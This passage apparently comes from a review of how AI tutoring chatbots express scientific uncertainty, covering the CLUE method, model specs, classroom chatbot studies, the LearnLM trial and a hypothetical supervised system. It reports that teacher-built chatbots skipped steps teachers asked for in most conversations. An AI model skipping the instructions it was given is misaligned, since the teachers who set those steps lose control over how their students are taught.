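2. CLUE calculates the model's uncertainty from these probabilities as their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. This is 0 if one verdict has all the probability and about 1.10 if the three are equally likely.
3. CLUE uses the model's attention (internal weights that link words in a text) to find the pairs of phrases that matter most to the verdict. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
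4. The three most important pairs go into a prompt, and the model writes its verdict and explains how they affect its certainty.

The team tested whether the explanations reflected the model's actual uncertainty by inserting random words into the texts. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted words that changed the uncertainty most. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13. With CLUE it was positive but never higher than about 0.10, so the explanations were still a poor guide to which words had affected the model's uncertainty.

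The human ratings are also weaker evidence for CLUE than they appear. Twelve people ranked explanations of 40 claims, with two explanations per claim from versions of CLUE and one from the ordinary prompt. Sun and colleagues report that the raters preferred CLUE's explanations about twice as often. But random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, compared with the actual 68% for overall quality, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for avoiding redundancy. Both versions of CLUE ranked above the ordinary prompt on average, but the raters agreed with each other only moderately at best.

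CLUE explains only doubt that comes from conflicts in the passages it receives. It would suit a student with two articles that disagree about coffee and heart disease, but not one asking about saffron tea, where the doubt comes from a lack of trials. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a school couldn't add it to most commercial chatbots.

### The developers' own rules

The companies that train the leading models publish rules for how those models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. This ranking makes sense for hedges about the model's own confidence, but it also marks down hedged answers in cases like saffron, where the hedge is part of the right answer. On questions with several perspectives, OpenAI asked models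 to give each view attention in proportion to its support, which is a reasonable guard against false balance.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asked the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to be balanced on contested questions but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also asked Claude to follow evidence and sound reasoning even where these conflict with official scientific bodies. That could help when a guideline is out of date, but only if the model judges evidence better than the committee that wrote it. The tests against graded evidence give little reason to expect this.

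Written rules are also only aims, and both companies' leading models still often guess when they don't know a fact.

### What teaching tools do in use

Many teachers now build their own chatbots by writing instructions and attaching course files. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 conversations between users and 35 such chatbots in higher education. They searched the conversations for 29 kinds of failure, using a model they had checked against human coders.

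In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbots skipped steps that the teacher had asked for. They overloaded users with information or questions in 37.1%, and failed to explain at the start what they could help with in 33.4%. Incorrect content was much less common, at 10.1%. A chatbot might also skip an instruction to say how strong the evidence is, so a teacher who writes one into a prompt should read some transcripts before relying on it.

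Liu and colleagues then surrounded the teachers' original instructions with new ones that targeted the six most common failures. In a trial with 200 college students and ten chatbots, the average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. The trial shows that a prompt can make chatbots follow a teacher's plan more closely, but it did not measure what students learned. The evidence on science is also limited, since only four of the 35 chatbots taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations.

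In their two-year record of Waterbot, a chatbot about water in Arizona, Shao and colleagues also scored 2,978 exchanges for words expressing certainty. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.63 and the users' messages 4.94. They take the gap as a sign that the chatbot's hedging needs better calibration. But people don't usually hedge a question, so a gap between short questions and 100-word answers is hard to interpret. Nobody compared the answers with the strength of the evidence, so we can't tell whether Waterbot hedged when the evidence was weak.

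They sensibly plan for the next version of Waterbot to cite its sources, state established facts more firmly, and hedge only on matters that are truly ambiguous. They also want shorter answers because, they say, long, complex ones went with shorter sessions, but their own results show that longer answers went with longer sessions.

Human review has a stronger record, at least in mathematics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the teaching platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, the LearnLM model drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

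The tutors sent 74.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts without edits. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat with the supervised model, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The supervised model was clearly better than hints, but its lead over human tutors could be due to chance, because the margin of error for that difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

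The trial's very low error rate should be interpreted with more caution. The team counts five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, but the tutors found them by reviewing the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any error that a tutor missed and sent on. LearnLM also had the full question and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception. An AI tutor asked about superconductivity would have no such help, and the person checking its draft might not know the answer.

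The usual checks on a product may not test how it handles scientific uncertainty. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 2,228 questions based on the Next Generation Science Standards. A refusal to answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. The team also dropped 89 questions on which three judge models had disagreed. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it would probably remove open scientific questions too. A high score shows that a model knows school science, but not whether it can tell a pupil that a matter is unsettled.

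Official safety standards have focused on other issues. The first version of the UK Department for Education's expectations for classroom AI, published in January 2025, covered matters such as filtering harmful content, monitoring, security and data protection. A product sold as meeting such standards may therefore not have been tested on how it words uncertainty.

### One question through a possible system

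Suppose a student types, "My aunt drinks saffron tea for her depression. Does it work?" The system below is hypothetical, but researchers have tested close versions of most of its parts.

A good answer would start by identifying what kind of uncertainty the question involves. Here the evidence is thin, so the answer should describe the trials rather than present "both sides". In existing tests, older models were poor at telling open questions from settled ones and at guessing evidence grades. Nobody seems to have tested whether current models can sort students' questions into settled, thinly studied and disputed.

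The system would then search for a systematic review with a graded conclusion. Search greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on the IPCC's confidence labels, but in that test the model could simply copy the labels. A search about saffron would mostly turn up reviews of capsule trials, which the system would have to distinguish from trials of tea. That skill matters more for this question than finding the review, and the label test doesn't measure it. If the search found no grade, the system should tell the student so instead of inventing one. Reading a grade from the model's hidden states isn't a good substitute, since simple word counts did better.

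Given the review, the model might write: "Saffron capsules may ease mild depression, but the trials were small and lasted only weeks. Hardly anyone has tested the tea." Models that had to quote medical guidelines rarely applied a claim to a broader population than the guidelines did, so requiring a quotation from the review would probably help. Training on a rubric could reward the sentence about tea if the rubric had a criterion for it.

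A separate program would check whether the draft's hedges fit the grade. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one way to build the list of hedges the program needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested the phrases, and another model wrote 20 sentences with each. The sentences made claims that nobody could verify, so that scores for how confident each phrase sounds would reflect the phrase and not the facts. Each phrase received up to 180 scores, which gives the program a range for "may" rather than a single value.

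That list is meant to match wording to confidence, so a developer would still have to decide which phrases fit which evidence grade. The Cochrane handbook, which matches words to grades, would be a good start. The program should flag both "saffron relieves depression" as too strong and "carbon dioxide may trap heat" as too weak. The scores for individual phrases don't measure how well a program would do this across a whole explanation.

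Mistakes accumulate over these steps. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time. The system should therefore send some answers to a teacher first, and it needs a way to choose which ones.

A model's stated confidence is a poor way to choose which answers to refer to a teacher. Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026), in *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, asked three models from 2025 to spot stereotypes in language-tutoring conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average confidence was 89.4% when it was right and 89.9% when it was wrong. Its confidence was below 70% for only 4% of its errors, so a system that referred answers below that level to a teacher would have missed nearly all of them. Stated confidence may be a better guide on science questions, but a developer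 would have to show that it is.

Signs that don't depend on the model's own judgement look more promising. The system could refer an answer to the teacher if it found no graded review, if the reviews conflicted, if the draft failed the wording check twice, or if the question was about a particular person's health, as this one is. No study described here has tested these rules, and the teacher's workload would depend on how many questions met them. In a class that asked 300 questions a week, referring one in ten would give the teacher 30 drafts to read.

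The UK trial shows that tutors can check drafts while pupils wait, but those drafts were about school mathematics. A biology teacher may never have read a saffron trial, so the system should show the relevant passage of the review next to the draft, leaving the teacher only to compare the two. Meanwhile, the student could see a link to the review and a note that a teacher is checking the summary.
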